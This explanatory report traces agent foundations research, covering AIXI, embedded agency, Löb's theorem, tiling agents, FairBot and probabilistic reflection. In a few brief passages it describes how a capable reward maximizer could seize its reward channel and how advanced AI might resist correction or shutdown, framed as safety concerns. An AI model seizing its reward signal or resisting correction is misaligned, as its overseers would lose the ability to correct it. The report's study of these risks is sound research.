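# How agent foundations research moved from self-reference to embedded agency to abstraction

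## What agent foundations is, and the three questions it has asked

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to be an agent: to hold beliefs, pursue goals, and reason about itself and a world larger than itself. The field developed largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers feared that machines smarter than people would by default work against human interests. Researchers in the field have mostly produced definitions, theorems and impossibility proofs.

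The central question of agent foundations has changed twice since about 2014. Researchers began with self-reference, asking how a system can reason about its own reasoning, or about a successor that reasons the same way, without paradox. By 2018 they were asking how an agent can be part of the world it models, a problem they named embedded agency. More recently they have turned to abstraction, asking which summaries of the world quite different minds would all arrive at. Each question comes from a complaint about the same textbook picture of a rational agent.

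### The textbook agent

In economics and much of AI theory, an agent has beliefs, which are probabilities, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. After an observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

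Suppose a robot thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or open. Trying the door is worth 10 if it is open and −5 if it is locked, while walking round the building is worth 2 for certain. The expected utility of trying the door is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the robot tries it. If the robot first notices a red light, which shows on 90% of locked doors and 20% of open ones, the probability that the door is locked rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Trying the door then has an expected utility of about −2.3, so the robot walks round.

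Why expect an agent to behave like this at all? One answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out for mathematicians new to the subject. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
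- They do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers (independence).

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Competition may also eliminate agents whose preferences run in a circle, because such an agent will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it began.

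The theorem doesn't establish whether any real system meets the four conditions. A more serious drawback, according to Levine, is that the picture assumes unlimited computing power. Exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation, and the number of possible courses of events the agent must weigh grows exponentially. The picture also doesn't include a list of hypotheses for the agent to start from.

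### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

The best-known attempt to supply that list is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* joined decision theory to a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff had devised in the 1960s. Agent and environment take turns: the agent sends out an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule by which AIXI picks its action at step *k*, when the last step is *m*, as follows:

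$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program, a candidate for how the world works. The last sum includes every program that outputs exactly this series of observations and rewards when a universal computer *U* runs it on the agent's actions. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out, which is Bayesian updating. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end. The alternating maxima and sums describe the planning, in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over what the environment might send back, chooses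 the best action after that, and so on to step *m*.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, but in any single environment another agent may well do better. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute its decision rule. Some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the general ones are impractical.

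Agent foundations researchers cared more about another defect, that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. The Cartesian boundary is the fixed line between player and game, which only the screen and the buttons cross.

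In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the player, Alexei, is separate from the game, and a good deal depends on that. His button presses are inputs to the game, so there is a clear answer to what would happen if he pressed a different one. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, in full detail. He can also treat himself as a single unchanging thing, since nothing in the game can alter the way he thinks.

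A physical machine has none of these advantages. It runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, that world is far bigger than its memory, and events in the world can damage or rewrite it. AIXI cannot represent this situation. Its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Theorists are still working on this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, using a construction that came out of MIRI ten years earlier.

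### Why anyone wanted the theory first

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's research agenda, gives the institute's fullest case for studying ideal agents before anyone could build a dangerous one. Soares and Fallenstein thought machines smarter than people were probably decades away. They also thought that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such a machine would by default compete with people for resources and resist correction.

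They argued that testing would not be enough to rule this out. Their example is an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. A simulation that modelled only the features of the board that seemed relevant would not have shown this. A much more capable search would find much stranger solutions, so its designers would need both a record of good behaviour in tests and an understanding of why it should behave well outside them.

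Soares and Fallenstein split that understanding into two parts: a precise statement of the problem that the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. Only the explanation has to wait until the system exists. They drew a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe considered a supposed chess-playing automaton and concluded that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. Poe knew about Babbage's calculating machine but lacked the idea of a search tree. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that, but a programmer who knows about the tree knows what a practical program has to approximate.

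AIXI is a small example of what such theory can do. Its goal is to maximize a reward that arrives through its input channel. One can work out on paper that a very capable agent of this type would do well to seize control of the channel and ignore whatever its designers wanted the reward to measure. Soares and Fallenstein raised this objection to a standard measure of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had based on the same model.

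The argument's weak point is the chess analogy, which assumes that powerful AI systems will approximate some ideal agent as helpfully as chess programs approximated Shannon's tree search. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty can look like general AI theory with no special bearing on safety, and that work begun so early might prove irrelevant. They replied that not preparing was riskier, and that the theory might never be developed without deliberate effort, because people can build powerful systems using methods they do not understand.

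They look right so far on that last point. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, and he still treats the work of defining an AI system's goals and beliefs as unfinished. But a sceptic about the theory's usefulness would also have predicted that engineers would get this far without it.

### The 2014 agenda and its changes of name

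The agenda picked its topics by four tests. A problem had to be open to progress now, neglected by other researchers, useful for making AI safe in particular, and dangerous to hand over to an AI system. Six topics came through, and four of them made up what the agenda called highly reliable agent design (HRAD):

- *Realistic world-models*: how should an agent learn about a world that contains it, and how can it find the things its goals refer to (diamonds, say) in a model of physics that may describe no such objects?
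- *Decision theory*: how can an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that, as a matter of fact, it is not going to take?
- *Logical uncertainty*: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to things that already follow from what it knows, such as where a ball will leave a complicated machine whose full design it has in hand?
- *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can an agent justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot calculate in advance, given that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits how far a formal system can vouch for its own proofs?

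The other two topics had a more direct connection with human control:

- *Error tolerance*: how can designers build an agent that accepts correction, for instance one that shuts down at the press of a button and has no motive either to prevent the press or to bring it about?
- *Value specification*: how can a system learn what its operators want, when nobody can write that out in full?

MIRI first released the agenda as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", with six supporting papers, roughly one per topic. It added the words "agent foundations" to the title in July 2016. According to an update on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the paper was due to appear in a Springer anthology, and MIRI wanted to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel. The six topics did not change. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*,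 a page on a personal wiki, notes that the term originally covered all six, but that MIRI worked mostly on the HRAD problems and some people came to use the term only for those.

"Embedded agency" replaced an older phrase, "naturalized agency", and became the usual label in 2018, when Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both at MIRI, published an illustrated series of posts under that name. The series regrouped the old problems. It kept decision theory under its own heading, put logical uncertainty with world-models, and placed Vingean reflection, correctability and value learning under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to something smarter than oneself. It also added a heading, "subsystem alignment", for the danger that parts of an agent start to pursue goals of their own.

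In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant described the series as "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations". He wrote that the problems were mostly the same, but that MIRI had previously presented them as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and now presented them as several sides of one mystery. Garrabrant helped make this change of name, the clearest in the field's history, and by his account it was mainly a change of presentation. The term "agent foundations" has continued to cover a changing set of questions. The *Agent foundations* page on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, takes most of its questions from *Embedded Agency* and lists logical uncertainty next to a question about abstractions.

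### Garrabrant's three periods

The division into reflection, embeddedness and abstraction also comes from Garrabrant. In December 2021 John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, published *The Plan*. It argued for working out abstraction first and complained that MIRI had mostly asked how to build a machine with certain properties when it should have asked what agents in general are like. Garrabrant disagreed in the comments and sketched a history of the field. He wrote that agent foundations was more focused on reflection (his word for self-reference) in 2014, then shifted towards embeddedness, and later towards abstraction, which he and Wentworth were by then both focusing on more than *Embedded Agency* had.

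Garrabrant also divided MIRI's work into three eras, which he named after the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). He said that almost all the people changed from one era to the next, but he believed they had all had roughly the same goal, to understand agency in general.

The two schemes do not match, because the eras are grouped by who was doing the research and the shifts by which questions they asked. The years before 2014 have an era but no question of their own, while the era that starts in 2017 covers both embeddedness and abstraction. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the preceding decade, and in a group that small, one person's change of interest can look like a change in the field.

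There is also reason to be cautious about Garrabrant's claim that the aim stayed constant. He made it while arguing about whether MIRI's slow progress should lower Wentworth's hopes, and slow progress counts against those hopes only if the two programmes had much the same target. He had also led the team for nearly five years and co-written its best-known text, and he was writing from memory in a comment thread. The rest of this report tests his account against the papers, the proofs and the record of who was working on what.

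## Löb's theorem and agents that build their successors

An AI system that can rewrite its own code, or design a better system, has to judge a system whose behavior it cannot fully predict. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might well reach superintelligence by building a generally capable system that then built or became something smarter. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successors. In their example, existing program-checking methods might be enough to ensure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would be harder to check because it would keep finding strategies that nobody had thought of.

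A parent that could work out all its successor's actions in advance would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), the draft paper that framed this research at MIRI. A parent building a smarter successor therefore has to rely on general facts about it, such as the rule it uses to choose actions. A tiling agent is one that can approve successors built on its own principles, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

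Tiling is part of a broader property, reflective stability. In the reference page *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it thinks the way it wants to think. Goals are the easy part to keep stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to deaths. Much the same is true of any agent that chooses its actions by their consequences. But this argument assumes that the agent can trust its own reasoning and its successor's, and the simplest formal model of an agent turned out not to allow this trust.

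### The Löbian obstacle

The agent in that model uses a formal theory *T*, which includes at least Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It has a goal *G*, such as that nobody ever comes to harm. It takes an action *b* only if it finds a proof in *T* that *b* → *G*, meaning "if I do *b*, then *G* holds".

Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so *T* can express statements about its own proofs. The notation □φ stands for "*T* proves φ". Now suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same theory, the same rule and the same goal. Its reasoning goes like this:

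1. The successor will do *b* only if it finds a proof in *T* that *b* → *G*. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does *b*, then □(*b* → *G*).
3. To conclude that *G* holds, the parent also needs to know that such a proof can be relied on, that is, □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*).
4. The parent cannot predict which action the successor will take, so it needs step 3 for every action the successor might consider.

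Step 3 looks harmless, since the parent relies on proofs in *T* for all its own decisions. But the logician M. H. Löb proved in 1955 that a theory of this kind can almost never establish such a thing about itself. With the symbol ⊢ for "proves", his theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \quad \text{then } T \vdash \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem with *b* → *G* as φ, if *T* proves step 3 for any given action, then *T* also proves that the action is safe. A parent that could complete the argument for every action could therefore prove that poisoning the water supply harms nobody, and its rule would permit the poisoning. The problem is worse if the parent trusts all its proofs, not only those about safety. If *T* proves for every φ that φ is true whenever *T* proves it, then taking φ to be "0 = 1" lets *T* prove 0 = 1, and from that everything else. Gödel's theorem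 that a consistent theory like *T* cannot prove its own consistency is this same case of Löb's theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct, for any sentence φ, a sentence ψ that is equivalent in *T* to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ is provable, then *T* proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". *T* also proves that ψ is provable, because it can verify any proof that exists, so *T* proves φ. This argument can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves that if ψ is provable, φ is provable too. If *T* also proves □φ → φ, then it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. *T* therefore proves that ψ is provable, and so proves φ.

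Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It affects even an agent that never builds another agent, because leaving its own code unchanged amounts to choosing an identical successor for the next moment.

### Ways round it, and what they cost

The easy way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Given a theory *T*₀, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus an axiom for each sentence φ saying that if *T*₀ proves φ, then φ. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the added axioms assert the soundness of *T*₀, not of *T*₁ itself. A parent that uses *T*₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses *T*₀.

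The theories eventually run out. If designers stack a hundred such levels, the agent gets a hundred generations, and the last one uses *T*₀ and can't approve a successor. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because the levels are ordered so that every descending sequence ends. Each generation can also prove less than the one before it, even though the goal is self-improvement.

"Tiling Agents" contained two partial repairs. One of them, Herreshoff's waterfall, is an endless series of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. Theory *n* treats theory *n* + 1 as sound provided that a small check shows that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, every check succeeds. But none of the theories can prove in advance that every check will succeed, so none can use the whole chain to prove its own soundness.

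The waterfall has a flaw called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at any time. It could press the button now or leave it to its successor. The successor will act only if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed, and the agent trusts the successor's proofs, so the agent can prove that its goal will be met even if it waits. Each successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button.

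The other repair is model polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol κ to the theory, standing for a whole number that no agent ever specifies. As long as κ is above zero, the theory accepts for κ − 1 whatever it proves about κ. Parent and child can then use the same theory, and only the unknown number goes down. According to *Vingean Reflection*, Abram Demski's report on a MIRI summer workshop, this repair avoids both the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle. A modified waterfall, in which each theory assumes only that the next is consistent, also avoids both.

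Consistency is enough for goals such as "no disaster ever happens". If a disaster did happen in a world that a computer could simulate, running the simulation up to that point would prove it, which would contradict the successor's proof of safety. Consistency does not guarantee that somebody eventually presses a button, so the agent cannot justify waiting for someone else to press it.

By the time of the workshop, researchers had solutions to both standard puzzles but were still dissatisfied with them. Demski tried to state this dissatisfaction in a testable form, in a report that credits its ideas to the other participants and to earlier work. In the notebook problem, an agent short of memory proves a difficult statement, writes it down, and reads it again a week later. The agent knows that it proved the statement but, for the usual Löbian reason, cannot conclude that the statement is true.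 The mathematician Nik Weaver had proposed that such an agent act on "I proved φ" as it would act on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs, but this solves the notebook problem without removing the original obstacle.

In the imitation problem, a copy of the agent has already chosen an action in an identical situation. The agent would save effort by doing the same, but neither repair lets it do so. Model polymorphism, for instance, lets an agent trust its copies about future decisions but not about the one it faces now. One commenter doubted that an agent should imitate its copies at all. An all-knowing predictor could announce that the agent was about to take some action, and the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. Demski responded by requiring that the copy had made its decision without imitating anyone.

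In the AI suicide problem, an agent with a strict safety rule chooses to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future. The waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves each time they inspect their own code. Model polymorphism also avoids it, though Yudkowsky argued that it does so on a technicality, since the agent trusts its later self only because that self is later.

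These repairs show that Löb's theorem does not rule out self-approving agents altogether, but the trust they provide depends on each agent's position in the chain. People rely on their old notes, their colleagues and their own present judgement without tracking any such order, and no proof-based design had reproduced that ability.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Researchers at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 put the same theorem to constructive use. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both defect and get 1. In the paper's version, the players are computer programs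 that can read each other's source code before moving.

Economists had known since the 1980s that a program can cooperate safely if it does so only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It defects against any program whose code differs from its own. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a single comment to the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve the problem either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

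FairBot instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true things, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is hard to guess what FairBot does against itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each copy is waiting for evidence about the other. Vladimir Slepnev first found the answer. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second one does, and let □ now mean "PA proves". The argument is then as follows:

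1. By the definition of FairBot, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. If PA proves "*A* and *B*", it proves each of them separately.
3. So □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. PA can prove step 3 by inspecting the two programs, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "*A* and *B*". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The same step from □φ → φ to φ broke the parent's reasoning about its successor. In that case φ was the claim that an action was safe, and a proof obtained this way was worthless. Here φ is a claim about the programs' own choices, and the programs make □φ → φ true by doing what they can prove they will do.

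The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, two copies of it defect against each other, also by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues note that requiring a proof for cooperation breaks the symmetry in FairBot's case.

The argument uses only what the programs prove, not how their code is written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different formal theories. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

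FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gives up a point it could have gained by defecting. Defecting against such a trusting program might seem mean, and Barasz and colleagues answer this objection with a deliberately silly example about a person with a cold who is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus counts as a CooperateBot because it could have mutated to make its host much sicker and didn't, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

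An improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, but CooperateBot does not.

PrudentBot has to run the DefectBot test in a stronger theory, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not cooperate even with its own copies.

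Barasz and colleagues call programs like FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents because their moves depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler programs. Provability logic lets us calculate these moves in stages, without searching for proofs. At stage 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later stage, a statement counts as provable in PA if it was true at all earlier stages, and as provable in PA+1 if it was true at all earlier stages except stage 0. A program's actual move is the one it settles on as the stages continue. The table gives the moves of the program named first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

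| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot using only PA, against itself | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot needs to consider how its opponent would treat a hypothetical third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

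PrudentBot is not the best possible program either. For any two modal agents that behave differently, another modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which one modal agent is optimal, but did not rule one out.

They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because real players do not exchange reliable source code and the proofs may be too long to find. They also had no account of bargaining, where there are several good outcomes and the players disagree about which to choose.

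### Why proofs, and what they left out

No one at MIRI thought that advanced AI would run on formal proofs. The abstract of Fallenstein and Soares's January 2015 survey, "Vingean Reflection", in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes an agent acting entirely on proofs as unlikely. Fallenstein and Soares chose proofs because proofs seemed to be "the best currently available formal model of abstract reasoning". Expected utility maximization could not model an agent building a successor when the agent knows what kind of actions the successor will take but not which ones. A proof can cover all of a successor's possible actions without listing them.

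Soares and Fallenstein added the practical argument that a careful AI might use formal methods before making a dangerous change to itself, as people often do when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software. They also responded to the objection that the difficulties were a quirk of logic, reporting that many of them carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability.

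Still, the model leaves out most of what makes reasoning hard in practice. A proof-based agent cannot treat an unproved claim as probably true. It has unlimited time to search for proofs. It also learns nothing from experience, whereas a real system would get much of its evidence about its successor by watching the successor work.

Of these, limited computing time turned out to be the easiest to add back to the model, while uncertainty and learning needed different mathematics. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots with this limit still cooperate, as long as the limit is high enough.

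Some researchers also questioned whether anyone had to solve the problem in advance. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to a post by Paul Christiano, proposed that people build a system about as good as a human at mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself tens of times, until it was perhaps ten or a hundred times smarter. That system would then devise a framework reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement. Its author had at first thought the starting system probably too difficult to build, but had come to see this route as a serious candidate for the best one. If it works, MIRI was wrong to count the theory among the things people cannot safely delegate, though the early rounds of improvement would still have to go well without that theory.

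Another way to avoid the obstacle is to keep part of the system fixed, as in a design Amin described in 2026. A language model, or anyone else, may propose any change to the system as long as it comes with a proof that the system's required properties will survive. A small, separate program checks the proof, and only this checker has to be trustworthy. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system never has to approve a new version of its own checker. For the same reason, the system can't improve the checker on its own. Whether that matters depends on how much of a powerful system its designers can leave unchanged, and "Tiling Agents" was about a system that might rewrite all of itself.

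### The tiling problem since 2018

In a 2018 update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He added that he was not putting much time into writing papers, and MIRI had recently decided to keep most new research private by default. The paper seems never to have appeared, and without a published proof, the solution does little to settle the problem for anyone else. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the tiling problem in *Understanding Trust* and cited the 2013 draft for the Löbian obstacle, but they cited no tiling paper by Soares.

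Demski and colleagues dropped proofs as the basis for action. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Their agents maximize expected utility, and they define trust by saying that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition covers an AI system and its later self, people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI that is content to let people change it.

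The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees heads. Most other agents refuse at that point, so before the flip they would have wanted to commit themselves to paying. An updateless agent has less reason to rewrite itself because it already acts as it would have committed to act.

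The theorem is easy to prove for an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so no version of the agent has to trust another. The approach also violates the Vingean principle.

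Their main result concerns a version that chooses one action at a time. The theorem allows only self-modifications that change a single later response and do not trigger further modifications. Suppose the agent considers such a change now, which would fix what it does in some later situation:

1. By a fairness assumption, the change is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way now without it, given that the later response would have been the same anyway.
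2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later one.
3. The agent assumes that it loses nothing by choosing its present action now and leaving the later one to a maximization that it has not yet carried out.
4. It also assumes that its separate choices will fit together, and it knows the rule by which it will choose. So the later maximization is just what it is going to do anyway, and the change gains it nothing.

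As the Vingean principle requires, the agent needs to know only how it will decide later, not what it will do. The weak point is step 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. It is also a strong assumption that separate choices fit together. An agent that gets $10 for pressing a green button twice and $5 for pressing a red one twice may keep pressing red only because it expects its other self to do so.

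A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes step 3 by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. This does not guarantee tiling, because the agent would stop wanting to modify itself only if its error shrank towards zero as it learned, across all the later situations that a modification could affect.

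Another gap concerns the agent's probabilities. The agent in the 2025 theorem estimates the results of its own future estimates, so its probability distribution has to describe itself. Demski and colleagues point out that such self-description has its own limits, and cite a framework for handling them that Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz drafted in 2013. They note that using this framework would make the theorem more rigorous but not much more realistic, because it can't feasibly be computed.

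## Self-reference with probabilities: truth predicates and reflective oracles

Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot fully trust a successor like itself. In 2013, researchers at MIRI tried using probabilities instead of certainty. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), Paul Christiano came up with the idea, and researchers developed it in a series of MIRI workshops. Christiano wrote it up with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called the result a "loophole" in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

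### A reasoner that almost knows its own probabilities

A truth predicate for a language is an expression *True* such that, for every sentence φ of the language, *True*('φ') holds exactly when φ does. Tarski proved that no consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic can contain a truth predicate for its own language. If a theory did, we could write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not.

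The 2013 paper replaced *True* with a function P that gives every sentence a probability. One can think of P as the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. These beliefs have to be coherent: provable sentences get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of φ is always the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". The language also has a symbol for P itself, so the reasoner has beliefs about its own probabilities. The reflection principle requires these to be accurate. For all fractions *a* and *b*,

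$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \quad \text{then } P\big(a < P(\text{'}\varphi\text{'}) < b\big) = 1$$

If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

A relative of the liar sentence shows why the principle is limited in this way. Gödel's methods give a sentence *G* equivalent to "the probability of *G* is less than 1/2".

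1. Suppose P(*G*) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle the reasoner is certain of this, and so it is certain of *G*. Then P(*G*) is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(*G*) is above 1/2. The reasoner is certain of this too, so it is certain that *G* is false. Then P(*G*) is 0, another contradiction.
3. So P(*G*) is exactly 1/2.

A reasoner that knew its probabilities exactly would now be certain that P(*G*) is 1/2 and not less. It would conclude that *G* is false, and P(*G*) would be 0. Open intervals avoid this contradiction. The reasoner is certain that P(*G*) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower open interval around 1/2, but this doesn't settle whether P(*G*) is below 1/2. It assigns that a probability of 1/2, which is the same as assigning probability 1/2 to *G*.

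Christiano and his co-authors proved that every consistent starting theory has a coherent P that obeys the principle. The proof maps each candidate P to the set of coherent functions that describe P accurately in the principle's sense, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find a P that belongs to its own set. The theorem requires accuracy to be preserved in the limit, and exact accuracy isn't. For example, "above 1/2" correctly describes 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but not their limit, 1/2. The reflection principle allows this error because "above 1/2" is compatible with every open interval around 1/2. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it.

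The reasoner still can't trust itself completely. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that a reasoner obeying the principle must give probability zero to being coherent and obeying a version of the principle. The simplest case uses a sentence *H* equivalent to "the probability of *H* is less than 1". If P(*H*) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of *H*. So P(*H*) must be 1. Suppose the reasoner also gives positive probability to being coherent and obeying the principle. If it is coherent and does obey the principle, the same argument shows that P(*H*) = 1, which makes *H* false. The reasoner must then give at least that positive probability to *H* being false, which contradicts P(*H*) = 1.

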